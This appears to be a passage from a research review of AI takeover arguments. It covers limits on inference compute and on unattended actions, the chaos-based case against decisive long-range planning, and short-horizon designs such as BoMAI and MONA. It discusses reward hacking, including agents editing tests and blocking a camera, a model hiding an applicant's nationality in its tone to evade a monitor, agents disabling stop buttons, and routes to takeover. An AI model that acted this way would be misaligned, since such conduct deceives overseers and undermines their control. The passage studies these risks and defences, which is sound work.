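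A single task also uses very little computation compared with training. Under the rule of thumb behind Osogami's estimate, writing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so Llama 3.1 405B would have to write about 45 trillion tokens before its inference compute equalled its training compute. A task of ten million tokens would take roughly 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the European threshold. Caparelli Piochi warns that the combined inference of agents can far exceed the computation used in training. This is possible across all the users of a popular model, but not in one task of ordinary size. A limit per task would need its own scale, and nobody has the data to say at what level danger begins.

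Caparelli Piochi proposes regulating inference without a single limit. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can select, then test their models for dangerous abilities at that budget. This requires no general scaling law, since the test measures the model directly. The proposal doesn't address results that agents store and reuse, or skills they learn after the test.

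### Many runs and rare loopholes

Osogami's point about parallel runs is also an argument that inference-time computation creates danger. As more agents work on a task by randomised search, it becomes more likely that one of them solves it very well, and also that one exploits a loophole and breaks a critical constraint.

Suppose each run has a probability *p* of finding a harmful loophole, and the runs are independent. All *N* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one finds it is

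$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of finding at least one loophole is about 63% in 10,000 runs and more than 99% in 50,000. A developer who tests an agent 100 times before release would probably see nothing wrong.

Runs of the same model on the same task are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that one task in 100 contains a loophole, and that a run on such a task finds it 1% of the time. The average is still one in 10,000 per run. Ten thousand runs on 10,000 unrelated tasks have a 63% chance of finding at least one loophole, as before. Ten thousand runs on a single task have only a 1% chance, because the task probably doesn't contain one. But if it does, about 100 of the runs will find it. Correlation makes it less likely that any run will find a loophole, but it also makes the discoveries come all at once, which leaves people less opportunity to learn from the first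 case.

Exploiting a loophole can do far less harm than a catastrophe. For example, a coding agent that edits the tests instead of fixing the program leaves its owner with a broken program. When the formula is applied to extinction, *p* must be the probability that one run finds a series of actions that defeats every human defence and does permanent harm worldwide. If an agent lacks the ability to do this, *p* is zero however many runs it gets. Nobody knows *p* for a much more capable agent, and it can't be calculated from the formula. Osogami claims only that such a loophole could "potentially" lead to catastrophe.

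The formula is also about using AI on a large scale more than about long reasoning in particular. Ten thousand customers who each ask for a quick answer produce 10,000 runs too, so the formula supports Osogami's claim about inference mainly where one user launches thousands of attempts at a single difficult goal.

### Choosing the plan with the best score

An agent may also draft thousands of plans and carry out just one. The rejected plans do no harm, so the danger depends on how the agent chooses.

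Suppose each plan has a true value *V*, and the agent sees only a score *S* = *V* + *E*, where *E* is an error. Let *V* and *E* be independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, so the best of 1,000 scores averages

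$$3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.6$$

Because the true value and the error vary equally, each contributes half of the winning plan's score on average, so the plan's true value is about 2.3.

The overestimate is disappointing but not dangerous, because a plan worth 2.3 is still far better than a random plan, which is worth 0 on average. With a million candidates, the winning plan's score rises to about 6.9 and its true value to about 3.4, so searching more still produces a better plan even though the overestimate grows.

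Errors with heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than on a bell curve, can reverse this. As a crude example, suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a bug that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its value. The highest-scoring of 100 plans usually avoids the bug and is worth about 1.6 on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 exploits it 63% of the time, so its average value falls to about 1 even though its score rises. If extreme errors are common enough, then as the agent searches more plans, the winner is increasingly the one with the largest error, and its true value drifts back towards that of a random plan.

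Even then, the result is a useless plan, since a random plan threatens no one. Selection is dangerous only if the plans the score overrates most are also harmful. This happens in Cohen's camera example, where a plan to seize the camera gets the highest possible score and harms people because the agent has to keep them away from it. Selection on a flawed score can thus make an agent more likely to choose a takeover, but only if its planning can produce a workable takeover plan and its scoring fails to mark that plan down.

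Better scoring reduces the problem. If four scorers made independent errors of the same size, choosing the plan with the highest average score from 1,000 candidates would yield one worth about 2.9, instead of 2.3 with one scorer. But scorers that share training data will probably share mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove mistakes they all make.

### A limit on unattended actions

Osogami would rather limit what agents do than how much they compute. A developer would give the regulator a list of the actions an agent may take by itself, a cap on how many it may take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The list would exclude any single action that would be catastrophic, such as launching a nuclear weapon. An agent that reached the cap would stop or consult a person.

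The cap on consecutive actions rises by one action at a time. Osogami calls a sequence of actions acceptable if its existential risk is low, and strongly acceptable if the risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions is strongly acceptable, agents may take *T* actions in a row.

The formal justification supposes that each sequence *z* has an unknown level of danger *g*(*z*), which is acceptable at or below zero. It also supposes that danger never changes faster than the distance *d* between sequences. If a known sequence *z*₀ has a safety margin of 1, any sequence one unit away from it is at least acceptable:

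$$g(z) \le g(z_0) + d(z, z_0) \le -1 + 1 = 0$$

In the simplest version, distance is the difference in length between two sequences. Two sequences of the same length are then at distance zero, so the supposition implies that they are equally dangerous. Ten weather forecasts, for example, would carry the same risk as any other ten permitted actions. Osogami can't intend this, having written that a longer sequence is not always more dangerous. The argument still works if *g* stands for the danger of the most dangerous sequence of each length, but then the evidence has to cover that sequence.

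No test can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. With 50 possible actions there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, sequences of length 10, and checking a million of them every second would take about 3,000 years. If a million randomly chosen sequences caused no harm, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million are harmful, but that still allows for nearly 300 billion harmful sequences. Osogami could fairly reply that agents use only a tiny part of this space, and that records of what they do are good evidence about ordinary use. Those records become less informative as agents get better at planning, because a better planner will choose sequences that nobody has seen before.

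Osogami suggests using a newly permitted length for some time and, if all goes well, treating it as the new safe baseline. Repeating this would eventually permit sequences of any length. If each step added one action and took a month, raising the cap from 10 actions to 1,000 would take more than 80 years. At a day per step, it would take less than three. Most of the protection therefore comes from the length of the trial, which Osogami does not specify. A trial without incident is also weaker evidence than the rule needs, since it suggests that sequences of length *T* are acceptable, while the next step requires them to have a margin of safety. Osogami also accepts that an agent might behave well until a date it has chosen in advance, in which case the trial would not be evidence of safety.

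Regulators would also have to decide what counts as an action. Osogami suggests counting steps that affect the outside world and ignoring internal reasoning. That makes sense if harm comes through actions, but it puts no limit on inference-time computation. An agent that thinks for longer may achieve more with the same ten actions, and one of the ten could be running a program with thousands of steps. Osogami answers that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended to check. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude coding agents that can run any code they write.

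The cap has to hold whatever condition the world is in when the agent starts, because nobody can observe that condition fully. Osogami suggests that this is not too demanding by pointing to ergodic processes, in which the starting point eventually stops mattering. Roughly speaking, such a process can get from any state to any other. A well-shuffled pack of cards keeps no trace of its original order, and more shuffling could in principle restore it. If the world were like this, it could recover from human extinction, so the assumption excludes the irreversible harm that the rule is meant to prevent. Osogami concedes that real environments are rarely ergodic and defends the rule as a practical compromise. Without ergodicity, the starting point can matter enormously. For example, a series of sell orders that has no effect on a quiet day might turn a financial panic into a crash.

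A cap may be worth having even without the proof, because it gives people regular opportunities to intervene, and a regulator can count actions more easily than it can assess the state of the world. Osogami presents the cap as a baseline for further research and openly intends it to slow the growth of autonomy. The cap is least convincing for agents that work together. Osogami would count all the actions in a joint project, but has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

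### The cost of running capable agents

Relying on inference could also make AI safer. Developers pay for training once, but when an agent's ability depends on inference, its users pay for that inference on every task. Ord calculates that if developers reach a given level of performance with 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a company could run millions of copies of a newly trained model on the chips it used for training. On these figures, a million copies would become 10,000. The company could instead keep all the copies and run each one 100 times more slowly, but this would remove most or all of the speed advantage that Amodei expects AI to have over people.

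If AI systems need a lot of computation at inference time, the first ones to match human workers might cost more than the workers do. Ord thinks this could give researchers and governments time to study such systems before they transform society. Stealing a model would also be less attractive, because the thief would still have to pay to run it.

The high cost of inference hinders plans that need many agents, such as taking over most of the economy's work, but it does little to stop a plan that needs one very good idea. Ord notes that someone could increase inference by a factor of 100,000 for a few important tasks and suddenly reach the level of a new generation of models. A company might easily afford this once, even if it couldn't afford it for every customer.

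Opinions also differ on whether agents that use a lot of computation are easier to monitor. They need a lot of hardware, which their users usually rent from a cloud company that can keep records and refuse service. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and judged that commercial providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them. But Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven. Ord expects oversight to become harder because training is best done in one enormous data centre, while inference can be spread over many smaller ones. Governments therefore can't find the most capable systems just by watching the largest sites.

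The need for extra computation at inference time may not last, because developers can train a model to reproduce what it previously needed a long search to find. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program. A neural network suggested moves, a search looked many moves ahead, and training then adjusted the network so that its choices more closely matched the search's. The developers repeated this cycle for 40 days. On a rating scale where the best human players were in the low 3,000s, the finished program reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone had reached professional strength, though search still added more than 2,000 points.

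Ord wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory do this successfully with language models, and that the process might stall quickly. Every game of Go ends with a clear winner, but most real tasks have no such clear result. If the process did work, capable agents would become cheap to run, so cost would limit their numbers less. Computation that a developer uses in this way before release counts towards the European threshold, but Ord points out that the obligations begin only when the company puts the model on the European market. Until then, a company could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing.

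## The case that planning far ahead gives no decisive advantage

Premise 5 of the overall claim is that AI agents that plan far ahead could win against people, even people with their own AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Ben Edelman disputed this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They accept that AI will surpass people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also accept that someone will build an AI that carries out strategies over several years. But they doubt that this AI would choose those strategies much better than people do.

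### Long-term AI against people with short-term AI

Barak and Edelman classify goals by when someone can judge the result. Engineers can assess a bridge design as soon as it is finished, so producing one is a short-term goal. Setting a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. An AI with short-term goals can still act in the world, for example by driving a car or trading shares.

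People defending themselves against a hostile AI, unlike a person playing chess against a computer, would use every tool they had, including AI with only short-term goals. Barak and Edelman therefore compare long-term AI with people assisted by short-term AI. They argue that AI could take control only if two hypotheses are true. Hypothesis 1 is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. Hypothesis 2 is that "in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful", so that any country or company limited to short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage.

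They spend most of their essay arguing against Hypothesis 2, mainly on the grounds that skill matters less the further ahead one plans, because the distant future is so hard to predict. They add that researchers may be able to extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system. Checking an answer is also usually easier than finding it, so people could benefit from reasoning they could never have produced themselves, just as undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover.

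Barak and Edelman also expect it to be hard to train AI to pursue long-term goals, because an agent rewarded only after a long series of actions may rarely reach a reward. If each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, the agent gets through 100 actions 0.6% of the time, and through 500 actions about once in 140 billion attempts. They conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and that a long-term goal will emerge consistently only if it helps with those objectives. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next token of human writing. If GPT-3 maximized its total score over a long text of its own, it could write "blah" repeatedly, scoring badly at first and almost perfectly once the pattern was obvious. It doesn't do this, because its training scored each prediction separately. Critics have since described ways short-term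 training could still produce long-term goals.

Rejecting Hypothesis 2 makes a takeover harder, but doesn't rule it out. People with equally powerful tools could still lose if attacking is easier than defending, or if they haven't put the tools to use in time. They also need to be able to tell short-term AI what they want. This is harder for a goal like "make sure nobody can release a dangerous virus", which has no answer that someone can check, than for a task like "find a flaw in this program".

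### The chief executive and the adviser

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can simulate the effects of a decision and explain its suggestion in terms the chief executive can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that pays off only if the firm sticks to it for years, and that the board would have to trust blindly because it has no short explanation. A chess program's queen sacrifice can be hard to explain in the same way, because it depends on an enormous tree of possible moves and replies.

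Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies built on long chains of moves and countermoves work outside games. Such a plan fails when something unexpected breaks the chain, and in business something unexpected usually happens.

The comparison depends on the human chief executive continuing to make the decisions. If the adviser's suggestions are usually better than the executive's own, a sensible executive will accept nearly all of them, and an AI will in effect be running the firm. Competition adds to the pressure, because a rival that decides in minutes gains an advantage while the executive reads explanations. The executive can still refuse a suggestion, but this protects the firm from an AI with bad goals only if the explanation reveals the danger.

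### What the Swedish test scores can show

If quick reasoning mattered most in long-term decisions, the people who make those decisions should be exceptionally good at it. Barak and Edelman test this using Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examination, taken from a study of Swedish politicians, *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017).

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
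|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if this kind of ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. Even the heads of the largest firms average only 0.85 standard deviations above it, roughly the top fifth. Similarly, a Science Norway article on research into top managers, *The people who become CEOs aren't necessarily the smartest in the company*, reports that for each chief executive of a large company, there are often more than a hundred people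 in lower positions who score higher on the qualities associated with managers.

The table also contains evidence against their explanation. Chief executives of larger firms score higher, and running a larger firm presumably involves longer-range decisions that affect more people. Some of the gap may also reflect how people enter each job rather than what the job demands, since doctors and lawyers have to pass difficult exams and chief executives don't.

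*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, offers another explanation. If chief executives also need something like charisma, and people with more of it tend to have lower test scores, firms will often appoint someone who isn't the best reasoner. The average test scores would then look much the same even if reasoning were valuable at every level.

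A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Suppose large firms appoint people from the top 0.1% in overall suitability for the job, and suitability follows a bell curve. Those people average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. If they average only 0.85 on the test, the correlation between test score and suitability is

$$r = \frac{0.85}{3.37} \approx 0.25$$

That link is weak. But if it held far beyond the human range, an AI that scored 12 standard deviations above the average person on the test, and was average in everything else, would be 3 standard deviations above average in suitability, close to the top 0.1%. Scores from Swedish men can't show whether the link holds that far out. They are decent evidence that a very clever person doesn't automatically make a good leader, but very poor evidence about an AI far cleverer than any person.

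### How quickly a forecast fails

The argument from unpredictability doesn't depend on the Swedish data. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast that starts out almost perfect soon becomes worthless. Suppose an error doubles at each step and begins as a fraction ε₀ of the whole range of possible outcomes. It fills the range after

$$n = \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon_0}$$

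steps. With a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰, that takes about 33 steps. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only about 10 steps, and doubling the length of the forecast requires measurements ten billion times more accurate. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these logarithmic returns and conclude that even unlimited intelligence could not predict some things.

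Pinball is even harder to predict. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty is about 240 million times larger, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as a bumper. No player, however intelligent, could know the ball's position well enough to predict many more bounces than that.

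Barak and Edelman's own example is the weather. Useful forecasts for the middle latitudes extend about 10 days, and *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019) estimates that measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would extend this by up to five days. But the limit may be further off than meteorologists have long believed. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. This cut the error at 10 days by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

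Vonich and Hakim could find these starting conditions only by knowing the later weather, and nobody knows how to find them in time for a real forecast. The same adjustments reduced the error by at most 21% in a different weather model, so they were partly compensating for GraphCast's flaws. The result weakens the case that the two-week limit is fundamental, but it extends the limit by weeks rather than years.

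We can't tell from this how long a step lasts in politics or business. According to AI Impacts, chaotic errors in the brain grow substantially in less than a second. In the slowly moving rock beneath the Earth's crust, the same growth probably takes at least 100,000 years. Nobody has measured a comparable figure for companies, alliances or wars, so 33 steps could last a month or a century.

Small gains may also matter more in a contest than in a weather forecast. If people know the state of the world to one part in a thousand, they can predict about 10 steps ahead in the doubling example. An AI that knows it to one part in a million can predict about 20, twice as far as its opponents, even though the returns are logarithmic. AI Impacts accepts that unpredictability reduces the advantage of greater intelligence, but objects that Barak and Edelman haven't shown that it nearly eliminates that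 advantage. It considers their conclusion, that people with narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, unlikely to be true.

### Growth and steering

Weather varies within a fixed range, so a forecaster who can't predict a particular storm can still use the historical average for the time of year. Technology and wealth have no such average to return to, or at least humanity is nowhere near it. Nobody can say which company will lead an industry in fifty years, but if one group's resources grow 5% a year and another's grow 3%, the first group's resources relative to the second's will increase by a factor of about 2.6 over that time, whatever happens along the way.

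A defender of Barak and Edelman could answer that such trends are simple enough for everyone to see, so an AI gains little from forecasting better. That seems right, but a planner could still benefit from acting on them sooner or more consistently than people do. It only has to keep acquiring resources, which takes patience and competence more than foresight.

An agent can also steer towards a result without predicting the path. Take the doubling example again, but let the agent measure its deviation *x* from the desired course at each step, with an error *e* of at most 0.001, and correct for what it measures. Only the measurement error is left to double before the next correction:

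$$|x_{n+1}| = 2\,|x_n - (x_n + e_n)| = 2\,|e_n| \le 0.002$$

With measurements this accurate, a forecast fails after about 10 steps. An agent that makes corrections stays within 0.2% of its course indefinitely.

Good pinball players do something similar. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and avoid the bumpers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* disputes Heninger's conclusion on these grounds, since people get very high scores even though the ball is unpredictable. The commenter adds that speed, accurate prediction and powerful interventions can substitute for one another, so a fast enough controller can manage with crude forecasts. Another reply, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, points out that the argument from chaos would apply equally to human planning, which plainly works.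 To rule out a takeover, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world.

These replies show that unpredictability alone doesn't make long-range goals unreachable. But they also weaken the takeover argument, because the agent has to intervene often and have enough power to correct its course each time, while people are also influencing events, possibly in the opposite direction. Cohen's agent avoids suspicion by behaving well until nobody can stop it. An agent that has to keep correcting its course must act much more often before that point, which gives people more chances to notice.

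### Short plans, speed and numbers

An agent can pursue a goal twenty years away without a twenty-year plan. If its only advantage is in short-term skills, it can look for a short, simple plan that uses them, such as breaking into many computers within a few days. In the invented example of a five-step takeover, an agent that looked only a little more than 25 steps ahead already had reason to attempt the takeover, so better long-range foresight would have added nothing.

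Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, among other skills, so they can't dismiss plans that rely on hacking just because the world is chaotic. They can reply that people's own short-term AI would be just as good at hacking, and that defenders could use it to find and fix weaknesses first. That reply is reasonable, but it concerns the balance between attack and defence rather than the value of foresight.

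Speed and numbers could also give AI agents an advantage without better prediction. A thousand copies of an agent that each work ten times as fast as a person would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year, however unpredictable the world is. Another commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* writes that "the AI doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". A tireless player who could play many games at once would win every pinball competition without predicting the ball any better than today's champions.

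Whether numbers favour the agent depends on who controls the hardware. If people run a million copies of short-term AI and a rogue agent has stolen enough computers to run a thousand copies of itself, people have the advantage. Barak and Edelman stress that humanity's achievements come more from accumulated knowledge and cooperation than from individual brilliance. In their example, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more earlier work. But copies of an AI might share what they learn faster than people can, and then accumulated knowledge and cooperation would favour the AI.

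### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reach a similar conclusion. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They think debates about risk pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. In their view, human brains have changed little since prehistory, people became powerful mainly through technology, and AI is more of that technology. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools, because they expect the uncertainty of the events themselves to limit how accurate forecasts can be.

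They restated their thesis in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long chain of causes links an improvement in AI to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. In their view, many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, in laws, institutions and the time people need to change how they work, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and adapt, for both potentially catastrophic risks and more diffuse ones.

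*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's popularity, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. A more serious difficulty is that the limits they describe apply mostly to AI that people have chosen to use. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, which slows the system's spread through medicine, but this wouldn't slow an agent that had broken into the hospital's computers. Their argument therefore gives more support to the claim that AI won't gain power overnight through ordinary adoption than to the claim that it can't take power without permission.

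### Barak's later view and the agents built since 2022

Barak's case had changed considerably by 2025. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published that year on his blog Windows on Theory, he expected AI to reach "AGI level", meaning roughly human-level ability across most fields, within two to four years, and to become superhuman in a growing number of respects over a similar period. He still argued that humanity could survive a superintelligence with bad goals, but he no longer based this on the claim that long-range planning has limited value. He now argued that the damage such an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example was North Korea, whose present arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but which today is poor and isolated.

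He uses computation as a rough measure of the balance between attackers and defenders. As long as defenders have much more of it, they should be able to keep order, as police forces and armies do now. He adds that very large attacks may be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks.

This version avoids most of the objections to the argument from chaos, because it doesn't matter whether a hostile AI gets its advantage from foresight, speed or numbers. But it relies more heavily on alignment. In the 2022 argument, people defend themselves with short-term AI that, according to Barak and Edelman, could not by design have long-term goals, whereas in the 2025 argument, superintelligent systems with acceptable goals have to outmatch those with bad ones. Barak accepts that if there were only one superintelligence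 and it wanted to destroy humanity, humanity would be doomed. The same could happen with many superintelligences if similar training methods gave them all the same flaw, because the defenders' systems would have it too.

In early 2026, Barak reported that AI's abilities were still improving exponentially. In *State of AI safety*, Barak (2026) considered it good news that models can monitor other models, but warned that they remain vulnerable to deliberate attempts to mislead them and that society isn't ready for AI.

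In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman underestimated reinforcement learning. They wrote that it had had very limited success outside games and similarly simple settings, but models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 have since gained much of their ability from it. Long tasks may also be easier to learn than the calculation with dead ends suggests. Hilton and colleagues (2023), quoted by the critic of Heninger's pinball essay, found that an agent needs a fixed amount of experience plus an amount proportional to the length of the horizon. That requirement grows much more slowly than an exponential one, though their agents didn't face the real world's irreversible mistakes. Tillman (2026) reports in *Two kinds of test-time scaling* that some models now keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they used on any task in training.

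The prediction that AI's power would come from short-term systems has proved more accurate. Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2022, but they mostly produce things like working programs and mathematical proofs, which someone can check when they are finished. By Barak and Edelman's definition, these are short-term goals, even if reaching them takes days.

This success is weak evidence about Hypothesis 2. Developers train agents mainly on tasks with checkable results because those tasks supply a clear reward, so agents would have improved most at such tasks whether or not AI can excel at long-term strategy. A fair test would have AI and human strategists run many similar ventures for several years and compare the outcomes. Developers would have replaced the tested models long before the results arrived.

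## The case for useful systems with short horizons or no goals

Some researchers who take the takeover argument seriously think it applies only to agents that choose their actions for their long-term effects. If other designs can do the useful work, nobody needs to build such agents. Michael Cohen, who made the argument, has helped develop two of the alternatives.

### A planner that looks N steps ahead

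The simplest alternative is to limit how far ahead the agent plans. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that learns how the world works and then plans in a deliberately false version of it, where time ends after *N* steps. At every step, the agent rebuilds this false world, finds the best plan within it, and takes the plan's first action in the real world. The agent may run for years, but it never chooses an action for the sake of a result more than *N* steps away.

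Holtman expects this to make oversight easier, because the agent won't work to gain new abilities that would help it only after *N* steps. Its reward function can also be wrong about the far future without causing immediate danger. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

How large *N* can safely be depends on how quickly the agent could take over. In the earlier invented example, where honest work pays 0.8 per step, a takeover lasting *k* steps is worthwhile only for an agent that looks more than 5*k* steps ahead. A planner with *N* = 100 would therefore not attempt a 50-step takeover. If it later learned to take over in 15 steps, it would have reason to try, even though *N* had not changed.

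A short horizon doesn't prevent gradual accumulation either. A trading agent that looks one month ahead will make any investment that pays off within the month, and by repeating this it could become very rich without planning to.

Holtman also designed an agent with several automatic stops, including one that triggers if the agent's expected reward rises above a set maximum, which could indicate a sudden jump in its power. The agent plans as if the stops didn't exist, so it has no direct reason to disable them, but it may have an indirect one. For example, an agent rewarded for making paperclips might work out that threatening people into helping would work better if it first blocked access to the stop button. Holtman concludes that no technique provably reduces the risk to zero, and that powerful agents need several independent layers of protection.

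### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) use a sealed room to enforce the short horizon. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in the room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI tries to maximise only the current episode's rewards. When the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give zero reward.

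BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the rewards it is designed to maximize, so power outside the room is useless to it, even if it has worked out exactly how to gain that power. Speed would help Holtman's planner but not BoMAI, because BoMAI's episode ends before any of its plans can reach the outside world.

However, BoMAI has to believe this. It might suspect that the number that counts is the one in the computer's memory, not the one the operator typed. It would then have reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later alters the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit everything BoMAI has seen, as in the case of the box and the camera.

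Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by making BoMAI favour theories that need little memory to run during an episode. They multiply each theory's initial probability by β^*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the number of memory cells it needs and β is between 0 and 1. A theory in which tampering increases reward has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, which should take extra cells. With β = ½, 100 extra cells make a theory about 10³⁰ times less likely at the start. They prove that as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless theories approaches 1. The proof assumes that accurate but harmful theories need more memory.

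The theorem shows only that this happens eventually, and puts no limit on how long it takes or what BoMAI might do in the meantime. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it has to consider an enormous number of complete models of the world. Its designers hope that practical systems could copy its safety features.

BoMAI also has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Its designers don't consider this dangerous, because people who discover a faulty answer can try again, for instance by asking for the best argument against the next proposal. Trying again works for a mathematical proof, but it is less reassuring for software that millions of people install before anyone finds the fault. BoMAI would have no reason to prevent the damage, even though it would gain nothing from it.

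The sealed room also makes BoMAI less useful for research that depends on slow experiments. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) argues that AI for biomedical research has to reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. BoMAI could suggest an experiment and receive the result in a later episode, but it would have no incentive to choose experiments for what it could learn from them later, so people would have to plan the research.

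### Approval one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent any series of actions that ends in high reward, including one that nobody understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose rewarding each action separately. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximise

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

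at each step, where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but training favours only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tests. In the first, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests so easy that even a bad program could pass them. This earned it a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

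In the second test, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

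The penalty may not have taught the ordinary model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still didn't mention it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third test resembles Cohen's story of the camera. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 point for each of two blocks it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The game ends when a camera sees a block go in, so the agent can score with both blocks only if it obstructs the camera's view. Suppose the honest route takes 10 steps and the dishonest one 25. They would earn 0.90 and 1.75 points, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will cheat. In the experiment, agents trained over longer horizons learned to obstruct the camera's view, but the agent trained with MONA did not.

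These results support the basic idea on a very small scale. The language-model tests had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three to contain a tempting form of cheating.

Whether approval prevents cheating depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan test, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The model being trained soon learned to influence that copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. So the overseer has to judge whether an action looks sensible without seeing how it turns out, which rules out one of the most convenient sources of feedback.

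MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that lists the expected answers. The agent has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. Each step therefore has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable damage. This may severely restrict a very capable agent.

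The method may also make agents less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues expect agents trained with MONA to miss good strategies that nobody can understand in advance. They think these agents could still greatly surpass people, because judging a good step is easier than inventing one.

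### Weaker pursuit of the goal

Other designs limit how hard the agent pursues its goal rather than how far ahead it plans. In quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, the agent takes actions from an ordinary source, such as a model that imitates people. It scores these actions and picks at random from the best fraction *q* of them, instead of choosing the best one.

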